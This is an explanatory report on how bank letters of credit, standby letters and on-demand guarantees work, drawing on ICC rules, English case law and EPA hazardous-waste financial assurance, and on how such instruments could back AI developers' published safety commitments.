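# Letters of Credit and On-Demand Guarantees as Models for AI Safety Bonds

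## What these bank promises are, and what an AI safety bond would be

A letter of credit is a bank's written promise to pay a named party a stated sum when that party presents the documents listed in the promise. An on-demand guarantee is a similar promise to pay up to a fixed sum when the bank receives a demand in an agreed form. Both are used mainly in trade and construction, where companies that barely know each other, often in different countries, want to be sure they will be paid. The bank decides whether to pay by comparing the documents with its promise and, with narrow exceptions, does not consider whether the facts behind them are true.

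This way of paying might be useful in AI. The companies that build the most capable AI systems publish commitments about how they will test and secure those systems, but a company that breaks one usually loses no money. It could instead have its bank promise to pay a large sum to an outside party if a published audit finds that the company broke a commitment, or if a safety report it promised to publish does not appear. Whether this would work depends largely on the details of banking practice, so this report describes the bank instruments first.

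### A sale of goods

Suppose a coffee roaster in Hamburg buys beans from an exporter in Santos. The exporter does not want to ship before it is sure of payment, and the roaster does not want to pay before the beans are on their way. They agree in the sales contract that the roaster will pay by letter of credit, and the deal then runs like this:

1. The roaster (the applicant) asks its bank (the issuer) to issue a letter of credit in favour of the exporter (the beneficiary).
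2. The bank sends the exporter its promise, with the sum, an expiry date and a list of documents. A typical list has an invoice, an insurance certificate and a bill of lading, which is the carrier's receipt for the cargo and also entitles its holder to collect the goods at the port.
3. The exporter ships the beans, gets the bill of lading from the carrier and presents the documents to the bank along with a draft, a written order to pay.
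4. The bank checks the documents against the list and pays if they match.
5. The roaster reimburses the bank, receives the documents and uses them to collect its coffee.

The order of the steps protects both sides. As Batas Natin's *Letters of Credit* points out, the seller gets its money only by handing over the documents that control the goods, and the buyer gets those documents only by reimbursing the bank.

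The bank has not inspected the beans. If they are a poorer grade than the roaster ordered, the roaster has a claim against the exporter under the sales contract (the underlying agreement), but it still has to reimburse the bank. Lawyers call this separation of the bank's promise from the underlying agreement the independence principle.

### Promises that pay on failure

An ordinary letter of credit pays the seller for doing its job. A standby letter of credit works the same way, but it protects the beneficiary in case the applicant fails to do something, so everyone hopes the beneficiary will never draw on it. A contractor building a hospital might have its bank issue a standby in favour of the hospital's owner. If the contractor walks off the site, the owner sends the bank a demand and a signed statement that the contractor has defaulted, and the bank pays.

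The on-demand guarantee serves the same purpose under another name. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), the business association that publishes most of the standard rules in this field, defines it in *Demand guarantees and counter guarantees in a nutshell* as an irrevocable undertaking to pay whatever the beneficiary demands, up to a maximum, if the demand complies with the guarantee's terms. Companies mostly use these guarantees to back performance, such as building or delivering something, but they can also use them to back a debt. They use them at every stage of a project, from the first bid to the warranty period after completion.

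"Pays on failure" is a slightly loose description, because the bank pays when the beneficiary asserts a failure in the right form. Under ICC's *Uniform Rules for Demand Guarantees*, the beneficiary must support its demand with a statement "indicating in what respect the applicant is in breach" (the supporting statement), unless the guarantee expressly drops that requirement. The beneficiary writes this statement itself, and the bank does not investigate it. ICC calls it an abuse to demand payment without an honest belief that the applicant is in breach, but the bank will normally have no way of knowing what the beneficiary believes.

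The same rule lets a guarantee require other documents besides the supporting statement. A hospital contractor could insist, for example, on an independent engineer's certificate that the work has stopped. A bank's promise could require an AI audit finding in the same way, without any new kind of instrument.

The distinction between a standby letter of credit and an on-demand guarantee comes more from where banks operate and how regulators treat them than from what the promises do. According to Trade Finance Global, US banks may not issue undertakings that require them to resolve factual or legal disputes between the applicant and the beneficiary, and most other countries have no equivalent regime for bank guarantees. American practice therefore developed around the standby. The ICC's rules for guarantees can apply to any instrument with the right features, whether it is headed "guarantee",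 "bond" or "letter of credit", and whether a bank or an insurance company issues it.

### The suretyship bond

Many people also call a suretyship bond a "guarantee", but its guarantor, often an insurance company, promises to pay only if the principal (the party whose obligation it backs) has defaulted, and only as much as the principal would owe. The hospital's owner would have to establish that the contractor broke the contract and show how much the breach cost. Under the ICC rules for these bonds, proof of default requires a final judgment, order or award, according to ICC's *The URDG in the world*.

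Under a standby or an on-demand guarantee, the beneficiary gets the money first, and an applicant that thinks the demand was wrong must go to court to recover it. Under a suretyship bond, the beneficiary isn't paid until the dispute is resolved. An AI developer would presumably prefer the suretyship bond. But the dispute would then be about whether, say, the developer tested a model thoroughly enough before releasing it, and a court could easily take longer to decide that than the model stays in use.

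Drafting can also turn one instrument into the other by accident. Words such as "without proof of default or loss" point to an on-demand guarantee, while a condition that the beneficiary prove default, or a clause limiting payment to its loss, makes the promise a suretyship. ICC warns against mixing the two, as when a guarantee is payable "on first written demand" but a later clause requires evidence of default. By December 2004 French courts had issued more than 300 decisions solely on which kind of promise was before them, according to an article by the guarantee specialist Georges Affaki, cited by Trade Finance Global. People who write about AI policy would naturally draft a bond as payable "if the developer is shown to have breached its framework", which describes a suretyship.

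### Which rules apply

Several sets of rules cover these instruments. Some are contract terms, which bind the bank and the beneficiary because the instrument refers to them, and others are law, which applies even if the instrument does not mention it.

| Rules | What they govern | Force |
|---|---|---|
| UCP 600 (Uniform Customs and Practice for Documentary Credits) | Letters of credit that pay for performance, as in the coffee sale | Contract terms |
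| ISP98 (International Standby Practices) | Standby letters of credit | Contract terms |
| URDG 758 (Uniform Rules for Demand Guarantees) | On-demand guarantees | Contract terms |
| URCB (Uniform Rules for Contract Bonds) | Suretyship bonds | Contract terms |
| Article 5 of the US Uniform Commercial Code | Letters of credit, standbys included | Law, as each US state has enacted it |
| UN Convention on Independent Guarantees and Stand-by Letters of Credit (1995) | International on-demand guarantees and standbys | Law in the countries that have ratified it |

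ICC's *The URDG and the ISDGP in a nutshell* states that including the word "URDG" in the text of a guarantee is enough to bring in all 35 articles. The parties can change or leave out most of the articles, but if they alter the central ones, a court may conclude that they wrote a suretyship. Banks have at times issued guarantees under the wrong rules, either UCP 600 or the contract-bond rules, with results that ICC describes as often disappointing.

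ISP98 and URDG 758 overlap a good deal. Under both, the promise is independent and documentary, and ICC regards ISP98 as the only set of contract rules besides URDG 758 that an on-demand guarantee can safely adopt. ISP98 is longer and more lawyerly, with 89 rules, and its drafters had American standbys in mind, including those used by government agencies, rating agencies and trustees. URDG 758, in force since July 2010, covers only the common problems and leaves the rest to the parties or the applicable law.

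ICC's rules do not cover whether a beneficiary's fraud excuses the bank from paying or whether a judge may order it not to pay, because two parties cannot settle those questions for the courts by agreement. In the United States, Article 5, a model statute that every state has enacted in some version, governs both. On most other points, the rule book that the letter of credit adopts overrides Article 5. The UN Convention has its own rules on both questions, and its text, reproduced in Legal Guide's *Bank Guarantees*, uses the single word "undertaking" for standbys and independent guarantees. ICC lists only eight ratifying states, among them Belarus, Kuwait and Panama. The United States signed in 1997 but has not ratified. A standby from an American bank would therefore most likely adopt ISP98 and still fall under Article 5.

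### What there is to secure

A bank's promise has to back an underlying obligation, and for an AI developer the obvious candidate is its safety framework, the published account of how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Much of a typical framework consists of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then the developer will tighten its security, restrict how people can use the model and monitor that use in real time. Such conditions could realistically be met. In 2025 several developers announced that new models had triggered their early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed the threshold.

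METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found other shared features in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Developers commit to protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from increasingly capable thieves, and they set conditions under which they would halt development or deployment. Alongside its framework, a developer usually publishes a safety report for each major model, covering its risks and the tests it went through. These reports are also called system cards, model cards or transparency reports.

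These commitments vary a lot in firmness, and the ones about halting are mostly weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on whether they had a clear policy of stopping development when safeguards fall short. The best four, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, got 50%, and the other eight got 25% or less. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at critical thresholds but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Wording like xAI's is a problem for a bond because an auditor can report that a company kept training after promising to stop, but would find it much harder to report that a company that *may* shut something down should have done so.

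Some of this has moved into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish frameworks. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues (2026) expect the way California applies the act to affect AI governance well beyond the state. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws. But according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, no law or proposal in mid-2026 required a developer's practices to be adequate to the risks. The federal approach is still self-regulation. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which centres on independent audits and internal controls. It seems to carry little legal weight, as the title of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach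 'morally binding' safety commitments* suggests.

An AI safety bond would be money that a developer stands to lose if it breaks a stated safety commitment. A bank's promise is one way to keep that money available, and a cash deposit with a third party would be another. The trigger document is the document that makes the bond payable when presented.

### Bonds that pay on harm

The word "bond" can be confusing here because in finance it usually means a debt that investors buy, and two published proposals for AI bonds use it in that sense. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) describes one of them, based on the catastrophe bonds that insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a special-purpose company, which holds it in safe assets. The AI developer pays them a yearly coupon, which Reti and Weil put at 10–14% of the sum invested.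 If a defined catastrophe happens, the special-purpose company releases some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose that amount.

They discuss three ways to define the catastrophe:

- Damages that a court awards. This is likely to be accurate, but victims and investors may wait years.
- A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access on its own to resources above some threshold. This is fast, though somebody has to work out in advance which measurements reliably indicate a catastrophe.
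- Total AI-related losses across the industry. This avoids arguments over which company was at fault, and for the same reason weakens each company's incentive to be careful.

Reti and Weil suggest that early bonds might combine triggers, for instance by moving the money into escrow (held by a neutral third party) when a technical failure occurs and paying it out once a court confirms liability. They expect the market to show which designs work.

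The other proposal, for "AI risk bonds", also holds investors' money in escrow and pays it to victims after a bad outcome, but it leaves the trigger even more open. Each developer defines the payout event before selling the bond. The reasoning is that if developers cannot foresee every way their systems might misbehave, a regulator's fixed list would soon be out of date. Investors are supposed to discourage vague or weak triggers by demanding a higher return on bonds that have them. In the accompanying economic model, the trigger is a number, τ. Investors lose their whole stake if the system's impact on the world, *Z*, is τ or worse. The return they demand falls as the expected impact improves. It also falls as they become more certain about the impact, as long as they expect it to be better than τ. The model works for any τ, so it doesn't help in choosing one.

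Both proposals account for a developer's conduct through the interest it pays. Reti and Weil would add a surcharge to the coupon based on an independent index of safety practices, and the AI risk bonds would use auditors' ratings in much the same way. A careless developer would pay more each year, but if a disaster occurred, the investors would lose the principal, so the developer would in effect have bought insurance.

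A standby reverses this. The bank pays the beneficiary and then recovers the money from the applicant, so the developer bears the loss, and the bank's risk is mainly that the developer cannot reimburse it. The trigger can also be a document about what the developer did, such as an audit finding, so payment need not wait for anyone to be harmed. That suits safety frameworks, which are promises about conduct. It also suits banks, which can check whether a report bears the right signature but would be poorly equipped to decide whether an AI system had caused a catastrophe.

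### Has anyone done it?

As of December 2026, no AI developer is known to have posted a standby letter of credit or an on-demand guarantee to back its safety commitments, and there seems to be no published proposal that one should. A developer could have arranged one privately, but a secret bond would do little to reassure the public.

The nearest ideas come from insurance and escrow. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, propose an insurer, owned by the frontier AI companies, that would enforce standards and review incidents with its members' money at stake. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists a mutual of this kind among the instruments that catastrophic AI risk might need, along with catastrophe bonds, special liability regimes and government backstops. It does not list bank guarantees. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes a closer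 mechanism, in which collateral is locked in a vault and then returned or forfeited, but the collateral covers individual jobs that AI agents do for customers.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) comes closest in purpose. It considers whether the United States could make a promise of restraint in AI believable by placing resources in escrow, which it would get back by keeping its word. Several of the difficulties it raises would also apply to a company. If the money is returned on a fixed date, the company can wait for that date and then do as it likes. If powerful AI offers enormous gains, any politically feasible stake may be too small to change the decision. The paper also raises the risk that a state with powerful AI might steal its deposit back, which is probably less pressing for a company dealing with a bank.

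The following case, including the dollar figure, is invented to test the idea in detail. Developer D, an AI company, has published a safety framework. To back the framework, D's bank issues a standby letter of credit for $100 million in favour of Trustee T, an independent body whose job is to hold D to it. D is the applicant, the bank is the issuer and T is the beneficiary. If T presents the documents the letter requires, the bank pays T, and D owes the bank $100 million.

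## Payment independent of the dispute

A standby or an on-demand guarantee involves three separate relationships:

- The applicant and the beneficiary have the underlying agreement. This is usually a contract, but ICC's rules for guarantees, URDG 758, also allow for tender conditions or some "other relationship".
- The applicant and the bank have an agreement that the bank will issue its promise, usually for a fee, and that the applicant will reimburse whatever the bank pays.
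- The bank and the beneficiary have the promise itself.

In the invented example, if D and T disagree about whether D broke its safety framework, that dispute is a matter for the underlying agreement, and the bank never has to judge it.

Article 5 of URDG 758 sets out the independence principle, under which a guarantee is "by its nature independent of the underlying relationship and the application" (the applicant's request to the bank). Article 6 supports this in practice by providing that guarantors "deal with documents and not with goods, services or performance". A bank that looks only at documents cannot be drawn into a dispute over the work itself, such as whether a wall is straight.

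### Defences the bank cannot raise

ICC's commentary on the rules gives the example of a bank that has guaranteed up to £2 million of a builder's obligations to its customer. The customer thinks some of the work is defective, and the builder denies it. The customer demands £500,000 from the bank, with a statement that the builder is in breach, and the builder asks a court for an injunction forbidding the bank to pay. According to ICC, the court should refuse because the bank isn't concerned with whether the work was defective or what the defects cost.

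The same reasoning rules out a long list of other excuses. The bank cannot refuse to pay because:

- the applicant kept its side of the agreement, or its breach cost the beneficiary less than the sum demanded;
- the underlying agreement was invalid, has ended or never existed;
- the beneficiary broke the agreement itself;
- the applicant hasn't paid the bank's fee, has become insolvent, or never deposited the cash it promised the bank as security;
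- the bank made a mistake and issued the guarantee on terms that the applicant had not asked for.

T would care a lot about the risk of D's insolvency. If D became insolvent the day before T's demand, the bank would still owe T $100 million and would have to seek reimbursement alongside D's other creditors.

The bank can still rely on its own dealings with the beneficiary. In ICC's example, if the beneficiary owes the bank £300,000 on an overdue loan, the bank may deduct that from a £500,000 demand and pay only £200,000, if the applicable law permits it. So T would be wise not to borrow from the bank that issues D's standby. Most legal systems also make an exception for fraud, and some courts make one for serious illegality, such as a breach of sanctions.

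The bank must pay even if there was never an underlying agreement, which could easily be the case with a safety bond. A safety framework is a document on a company's website, and it is far from clear that publishing one creates a contract with anybody. The bank would still have to pay T, but if D then asked for the money back, T would have to show that it had a right to keep it.

Banks want this rule as much as beneficiaries do. In 1985, in *Esal Commodities v Oriental Credit Ltd*, the English Court of Appeal considered a bond that promised payment on demand if the supplier failed to carry out the contract "in perfect performance". The court held that the bond was payable on demand, even though those words appear to require an actual failure by the supplier. Lord Justice Ackner reasoned that otherwise the bank could never safely pay unless the supplier admitted the breach or a court found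 one.

### The Libyan greenhouses

The best-known English case on the principle is the Court of Appeal's *Edward Owen Engineering Ltd v Barclays Bank International Ltd* (1978). In November 1976 Edward Owen, a Hampshire company, agreed to supply and build about five acres of greenhouses in Libya for a state enterprise at a price of £502,030. The Libyan customers were to pay in instalments through a confirmed letter of credit, in which a second bank adds its own promise to pay. Before signing, they also insisted on a performance guarantee for 10% of the price.

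The guarantee depended on a chain of three promises. The Umma Bank, a Libyan state bank, promised to pay the customers £50,203 on their first demand. Barclays promised to pay the Umma Bank "on demand without proof or conditions". Edward Owen promised to reimburse Barclays and agreed to treat any payment Barclays made as conclusive evidence that Barclays had owed it, so the company could not later dispute the payment with its own bank.

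The letter of credit that arrived in January 1977 was useless to Edward Owen because no second bank had confirmed it and it allowed payment only with the customers' authorisation. The company sent a telex and then sent an employee to Libya, but could not get the terms changed. In March it wrote to the customers that the guarantee had no effect because the letter of credit was not operative. The customers called the guarantee anyway, the Umma Bank claimed on Barclays, and Edward Owen got a temporary injunction against payment. A High Court judge lifted the injunction, and the company appealed.

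Edward Owen had a strong grievance. On the evidence before the court, only the customers appeared to be in default, and they had not suggested what the company had done wrong. The contract required all disputes to be heard in the Libyan courts, where the company would be suing an arm of the Libyan state. The company's lawyers said it would be practically impossible to get a visa to bring the claim.

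The Court of Appeal nevertheless held unanimously that Barclays had to pay. Lord Justice Browne was willing to assume that the customers had broken the contract and that Edward Owen had been entitled to cancel it, but he said this came nowhere near establishing fraud, the only thing that could have excused the bank. Lord Denning called such guarantees "virtually promissory notes payable on demand". He accepted that a customer could demand payment over a trivial or imaginary breach, and that the bank would hardly ever be able to prove the demand dishonest. The court was mainly concerned that businesses would stop trusting bank promises if judges interfered with them.

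Lord Denning thought that the guarantee worked rather like a 10% discount, since a customer could always call it, and that a wise supplier would allow for this in its quote. Lord Justice Geoffrey Lane said that Edward Owen should have either refused the terms or adjusted its price.

An AI developer can't follow the second half of that advice, because it isn't selling T anything and has no price to raise. Its protection has to come from the list of documents that T must present. According to Trans-Lex's *Autonomy and strict compliance of letters of credit and bank guarantees* (2022), the independence principle protects the beneficiary, while strict compliance with the documentary terms protects the applicant and the bank. Edward Owen had accepted a guarantee that required no documents beyond the demand. D could insist on a signed audit finding, so that T could not get the money merely by asking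 for it.

### Pay first, argue later

Bankers use the phrase "pay first, argue later" for payment made before any proof of breach or loss. ICC's *The road to URDG 758* reports that early writers traced the idea to a clause in some Italian sale contracts that barred a buyer from claiming damages until it had paid the price. Another reported origin is the "clause Isabel", supposedly named after a Cuban trade officer.

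The commercial reason for payment on demand is that it could replace a cash deposit. Before on-demand guarantees became common, a buyer with enough bargaining power could demand a deposit from the seller and take the money if the work went badly. This tied up the seller's cash. A bank's promise to pay on demand gave the buyer nearly the same security, and the seller could keep its money in the business until the buyer called the guarantee.

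Whoever holds the money during a dispute has a large advantage. The other side has to sue, pay for the lawsuit, wait for the result and hope that its opponent is still solvent. The High Court case *GMC Utilities Group Ltd v Sumitomo Electric Industries Ltd* (2026) shows how hard companies will fight over who holds the money. Sumitomo was building an undersea power link between Wales and Ireland, and in October 2024 it demanded payment under a bond over delays that it blamed on its subcontractor, GMC. GMC agreed to put €3,936,366 into escrow so that Sumitomo would withdraw the demand. A letter from GMC's solicitors provided that Sumitomo would get all of it unless the two sides settled, obtained an adjudicator's decision or started proceedings by 7 March 2025. A year after that date, they were in court over whether the letter was binding and what their escrow agreement meant.

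### Who keeps the money

Being paid on demand doesn't entitle the beneficiary to keep all the money. The leading authority is the Court of Appeal's *Cargill International SA v Bangladesh Sugar & Food Industries Corporation* (1997). Cargill had sold 12,500 tonnes of sugar to a Bangladeshi state corporation and provided a bond for $526,273.15, about 10% of the price. The buyer complained that the ship was too old and had arrived late. Cargill replied that the buyer had caused the delay and had lost nothing anyway, because the market price of sugar had fallen.

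The court had to assume that Cargill was in breach. It held that the corporation could call the whole bond even if the breach had caused it no loss, but could keep only as much as it had actually lost. Unless the contract clearly provides otherwise, there must eventually be an "accounting" between the parties. The beneficiary must return any amount above its loss and can sue for any shortfall.

The corporation thought its contract did provide otherwise, since it described the bond as "liable to be forfeited" if Cargill failed to fulfil any term. Lord Justice Potter decided that "forfeit" was shorthand for the right to call the bond. The word described what the bank had to do and did not settle what the corporation could keep. He also thought that letting a buyer with no loss keep half a million dollars would be an unreasonable windfall, and that the parties would have needed much plainer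 words to agree to it. He contrasted this bond with the 1% bid bond Cargill had given earlier, which was a true deposit that the corporation could have kept if Cargill had won the tender and then refused to sign.

In two later cases, the accounting required the beneficiary to repay much of what it had collected. In *Tradigrain v State Trading Corporation of India*, summarised in ICC's *2005 LC Case Summaries* (2005), an Indian buyer of wheat had collected a full bond of $908,250 although the seller owed it only about $100,000. The judge ordered it to repay $807,580.45 and treated the excess as a debt under an implied term of the sale contract. In the High Court case *Glencore Energy UK Limited v Nis J.S.C. Novi Sad* (2023), a Serbian oil company had collected $2.094 million for the cost of storing contaminated crude. Both sides accepted that it would have to return any excess but disputed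 the amount. Gateley's *What happens if there is an overpayment on a performance bond?* (2024) reports that it had to give back $1.032 million, nearly three years after its demand. The wheat case took even longer, as a Swiss court was already dealing with it in 1998.

This is a serious problem for a safety bond, because a trustee loses nothing when an AI company skips a test, whereas a buyer may lose money when sugar arrives late. If T presents the right documents, collects $100 million, and later proves in court that D broke its framework, T might still have to repay the full amount under the rule in *Cargill*. D would have lost only the use of the money until T repaid it. At a hypothetical financing cost of 8% a year, three years without $100 million would cost D about $24 million, less any interest T had to add when repaying.

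Lord Justice Potter considered a version of this objection. The corporation had argued that the seller would have no incentive to perform if the corporation could not keep the bond money. He answered that early payment was itself an incentive and left the seller with the burden of suing to recover the money. His answer seems right for a sugar trader, which will usually owe damages as well if it performs badly, but it is less convincing for D, which would owe T no damages.

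So the underlying agreement between D and T must make clear that T is entitled to the whole sum if D breaks a listed commitment, even if no one has suffered a loss. The table uses invented figures to compare the results with and without such a clause, applying *Cargill* where there is none.

| What the court finds | Agreement silent | Agreement says T earns the sum on breach |
|---|---|---|
| D broke a commitment, and T lost nothing | T repays $100 million | T keeps $100 million |
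| D broke a commitment, and T lost $2 million | T repays $98 million | T keeps $100 million |
| D broke no commitment | T repays $100 million | T repays $100 million |

The last row is the same in both columns because the clause removes only the argument about loss. D could still sue, arguing that it had done nothing wrong.

The clause needs careful wording, because the natural phrase, that D "forfeits" the bond, was not enough in *Cargill*. English decisions do not bind American courts, so it is safer to state the point expressly than to rely on whichever rule a court might imply. A court might still strike down a clear clause as a contractual penalty. The trial judge in *Cargill* said he would have done so, and the Court of Appeal left the question open.

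### The rules that required a judgment

An applicant that dislikes paying first could propose a bond payable only after a court or arbitrator has found a breach. ICC tried this in 1978, with poor results.

In 1968, exporters and their banks began the work that led to the Uniform Rules for Contract Guarantees, ICC publication 325. There were no standard terms for guarantees at the time, and each text tended to favour whichever side had more power. That was usually the buyer, often a state body in a developing country. These buyers had seen contractors leave behind huge, badly planned projects, and they wanted money quickly without having to prove their case in a foreign court. Sellers worried about unfair calls. The rules favoured sellers. If a performance guarantee listed no documents, or asked only for the beneficiary's own statement, article 9 required either a court decision or arbitral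 award justifying the claim, or the applicant's written consent to the claim and the amount.

This was still a documentary rule in a narrow sense, since a bank can check whether somebody has handed it a judgment. But ICC now concedes that it made the guarantees almost indistinguishable from suretyships. The rules were also muddled, because one article affirmed that the guarantee was independent while others made payment depend on proof of default. Few people used the rules, and soon almost nobody did. ICC no longer lists them among its publications.

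Roy Goode, the English commercial lawyer who later helped to write the replacement for the 1978 rules, gave two reasons why they failed. He wrote in *The New I.C.C. Uniform Rules for Demand Guarantees* that they were too far removed from market practice and from "the realities of negotiating power", and that requiring a judgment largely defeated the purpose of a guarantee meant to replace a cash deposit.

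ICC took a decade and eleven drafts to produce the replacement. The working group could not agree on what a beneficiary should have to present until a small group chaired by Goode found a compromise. The resulting rules, URDG 458, took effect in April 1992 and required the supporting statement but no proof. An interviewer for DCInsight, ICC's trade-finance magazine, later suggested to Goode that the statement requirement was perhaps the most controversial article in the rules, though he thought most people had come to accept it. The World Bank and the international federation of consulting engineers adopted the rules in their guarantee forms. The 2010 revision, URDG 758, kept the compromise and replaced vague standards with definite ones, such as five business days to examine a demand instead of a "reasonable time".

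The compromise still allowed stricter bonds, since the parties could require a dispute board's decision or even an arbitral award. The ICC's separate rules for contract bonds also still provide for bonds that pay only after a judgment. The text of those rules, reproduced by the United Nations, gives their purpose as ensuring that the beneficiary recovers what it is owed even if the principal is insolvent. Such bonds protect against bankruptcy but not against delay, which is probably the bigger problem with a large AI developer.

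A safety bond payable only after adjudication might not fail as the 1978 rules did. Goode's point about purpose does seem to apply, since a bond that pays after years of litigation is a poor substitute for cash, but his point about negotiating power doesn't. The 1978 rules failed in a market where buyers, such as Edward Owen's Libyan customers, could refuse a weak guarantee and take their business elsewhere. A developer volunteering a safety bond would write the terms itself, and might well choose the trustee too. Nobody on the other side could reject the bond, so it could last for years even if it almost never paid. That could change if a government or a large customer made an acceptable bond a condition of doing business with the developer. That government or customer would then have the power the Libyan buyers had, and could insist on payment before the dispute was resolved.

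## Who may demand payment, and under what promise

D addressed its safety framework to the general public. A bank can't address a letter of credit that way, because somebody has to sign the demand. According to *URDG 758 in operation*, ICC's guide to the guarantee rules, a guarantee may name several beneficiaries, but issuing one to an open-ended class such as "the minority shareholders of company X" is poor practice. If a bank does so anyway, an agent or trustee should represent the class. The public is an even more open-ended class, so D needs somebody like T to act for the public.

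### What D and T would sign

Under ICC's rules, T's supporting statement must say how D has broken its obligations "under the underlying relationship". If the letter of credit doesn't identify that relationship, T may be unable to write a valid statement, or T may write one anyway and the bank will pay even if D protests that the breach concerns some other promise. ICC's guide gives the example of an exporter with two sales contracts with the same importer and a guarantee for only one. Unless the guarantee names the contract, the importer can demand payment under it for a breach of the other contract. According to ICC, experience shows that beneficiaries make fewer false statements when they have to name the contract.

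An AI developer could easily have this problem, since it may have made overlapping promises in successive versions of its framework, in documents it publishes under state law and in joint commitments with the government. An American standby under ISP98 need not follow URDG 758 on this point, but D has the same interest in naming the promise the money secures. The letter risks becoming a suretyship if its wording ties the bank's debt to D's, for example by promising to pay "what the applicant owes", but naming the promise does not create that risk.

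D and T would therefore sign a short contract. Its main terms might be these, with invented figures:

- D promises T that it will keep 12 commitments, copied into a schedule from the current framework. If the contract referred to the framework "as updated from time to time", D could cancel a commitment by editing its website.
- T must demand payment within 20 business days of receiving a trigger document.
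- T may keep the whole $100 million after a breach, whatever its loss.
- The bank pays the money into a separate trust, which may spend it only on purposes named in the contract.
- D pays T's expected costs five years in advance and cannot dismiss T.
- T may release the letter or agree to change it only in listed circumstances.

English and American courts generally won't enforce a contract in which only one side gives anything, but T's promise to administer the bond is probably enough to satisfy them.

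D would also sign the bank's application form and reimbursement agreement. If D is a subsidiary with little money, its parent company could instruct the bank and be liable for reimbursing it, while the letter still names D as the applicant.

### Letters of credit for hazardous-waste sites

The closest public precedent is in American environmental law. Before Congress passed the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) in 1976, owners had abandoned many hazardous-waste sites and left the damage behind. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) responded by requiring owners to show in advance that money would be available to close a site safely. EPA's *Standards Applicable to Owners and Operators of Hazardous Waste Treatment* (1982) revised rules from January 1981 that had let owners choose among a trust fund, a letter of credit and a surety bond. The later rules also allow insurance,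 and they let a company meet the requirement by showing that its own finances are strong enough.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Requirements* (2013) sets out the letter-of-credit option in section 264.143(d). It works like this:

1. The owner estimates what it would cost to hire an outside firm to close the site, at the point in the site's life when closing it would be most expensive.
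2. The owner's bank issues an irrevocable standby letter of credit for at least that amount. The beneficiary is EPA's regional administrator or, in nearly every state, the state's own regulator. The owner of a new site must deliver the letter at least 60 days before the first waste arrives.
3. The owner also sets up a standby trust, run by a trustee that a government agency supervises. The trust can stay empty until the regulator draws on the letter.
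4. If the owner fails to close the site as its plan and permit require, the regulator takes enforcement action under section 3008 of RCRA. Once it has reached a final determination that the owner failed, it may draw.
5. The regulator sends the bank a sight draft (one payable on presentation) and a signed certificate.
6. The bank pays the money directly into the standby trust, and the regulator tells the trustee which closure bills to pay.

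Section 264.151(d) fixes the wording of the letter, and the Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy's *Irrevocable Standby Letter of Credit* (2021) reproduces it with the state's director as beneficiary. The regulator certifies in one sentence that the amount of the draft "is payable pursuant to regulations issued under authority of" RCRA.

The regulator can also draw when the letter is about to lapse. The letter renews automatically each year unless the bank gives at least 120 days' notice. Suppose a letter expires on 31 December, and the owner and the regulator both receive the bank's notice on 2 September. The owner then has until 1 December to provide a replacement that the regulator approves. If it doesn't, the regulator has to draw during the remaining 30 days, even if the owner has done nothing wrong at the site. The regulator may wait longer only if the bank extends the letter.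 EPA's *RCRA Subtitle C Financial Assurance Instrument Fact Sheet* (2015) warns that if the regulator misses the deadline, the letter may lapse and the money may be gone.

The bank has no part in establishing the facts in either case:

| Reason for the draw | What the regulations require first | What the bank receives |
|---|---|---|
| The owner did not close the site properly | A final determination under section 3008 | The draft and the certificate |
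| The letter is about to lapse | 90 days since the notice without an approved replacement | The draft (the wording for this case does not mention the certificate) |

The bank never sees the section 3008 determination, so if a regulator signed the certificate without one, the bank would have no way of knowing and would pay. Under the same regulations, by contrast, a surety that has guaranteed that the site will be closed becomes liable when the owner fails to close it. After a final determination of failure, the surety must either close the site or pay the full amount into the trust.

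T could use a similar certificate, stating that the money is payable under its contract with D. The certificate would also need to name the broken commitment, because the waste certificate does not say what the owner did wrong and so does not meet ICC's requirement for a supporting statement. Waste letters are not subject to that requirement because they adopt either UCP 600 or the Uniform Commercial Code.

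A short certificate is easier to trust from a regulator than from T. A regulator acts under a statute and must complete a formal process before it draws, whereas T would sign under a contract alone. The contract should therefore require someone other than T to make a finding before T may sign.

The use of the money also differs. A waste regulator spends it on the closure work that the owner failed to do, but T can't buy a safety test that D should have run before releasing a model. If T paid for later tests of the same model, D might spend less on its own testing. The contract should direct the money to a purpose that doesn't benefit D, such as grants for research on other companies' systems.

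### How the waste scheme has worked

Nobody appears to have published national figures on how often regulators draw on these letters. A likely reason is that EPA had no history of which instruments companies had used or what problems had arisen with the institutions behind them. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Continued EPA Leadership Will Support State Needs for Information and Guidance* (2005) reported this gap when the requirements were already more than 20 years old.

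The EPA Office of Inspector General had records from only four states, covering more than 470 facilities. Letters of credit made up 18% of the instruments, while the largest share, 40%, relied on the finances of the company or an affiliate. Officials also named 21 problem facilities, but financial assurance was the main problem at only three. The owners of all three had abandoned the site, become insolvent or filed for bankruptcy. The other faults there were low cost estimates and trouble continuing an insurance policy, and no bank had refused to honour a letter of credit. This is mildly encouraging, but it covers only the sites that officials happened to mention. The Office rated letters of credit as low-risk for the regulator and expensive for the company.

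An earlier audit by the EPA Office of Inspector General, *RCRA Financial Assurance for Closure and Post-Closure* (2001), found many cases in which the instruments seemed to work as intended. It also found some problems with letters of credit, and 19% of its sample had no financial assurance.

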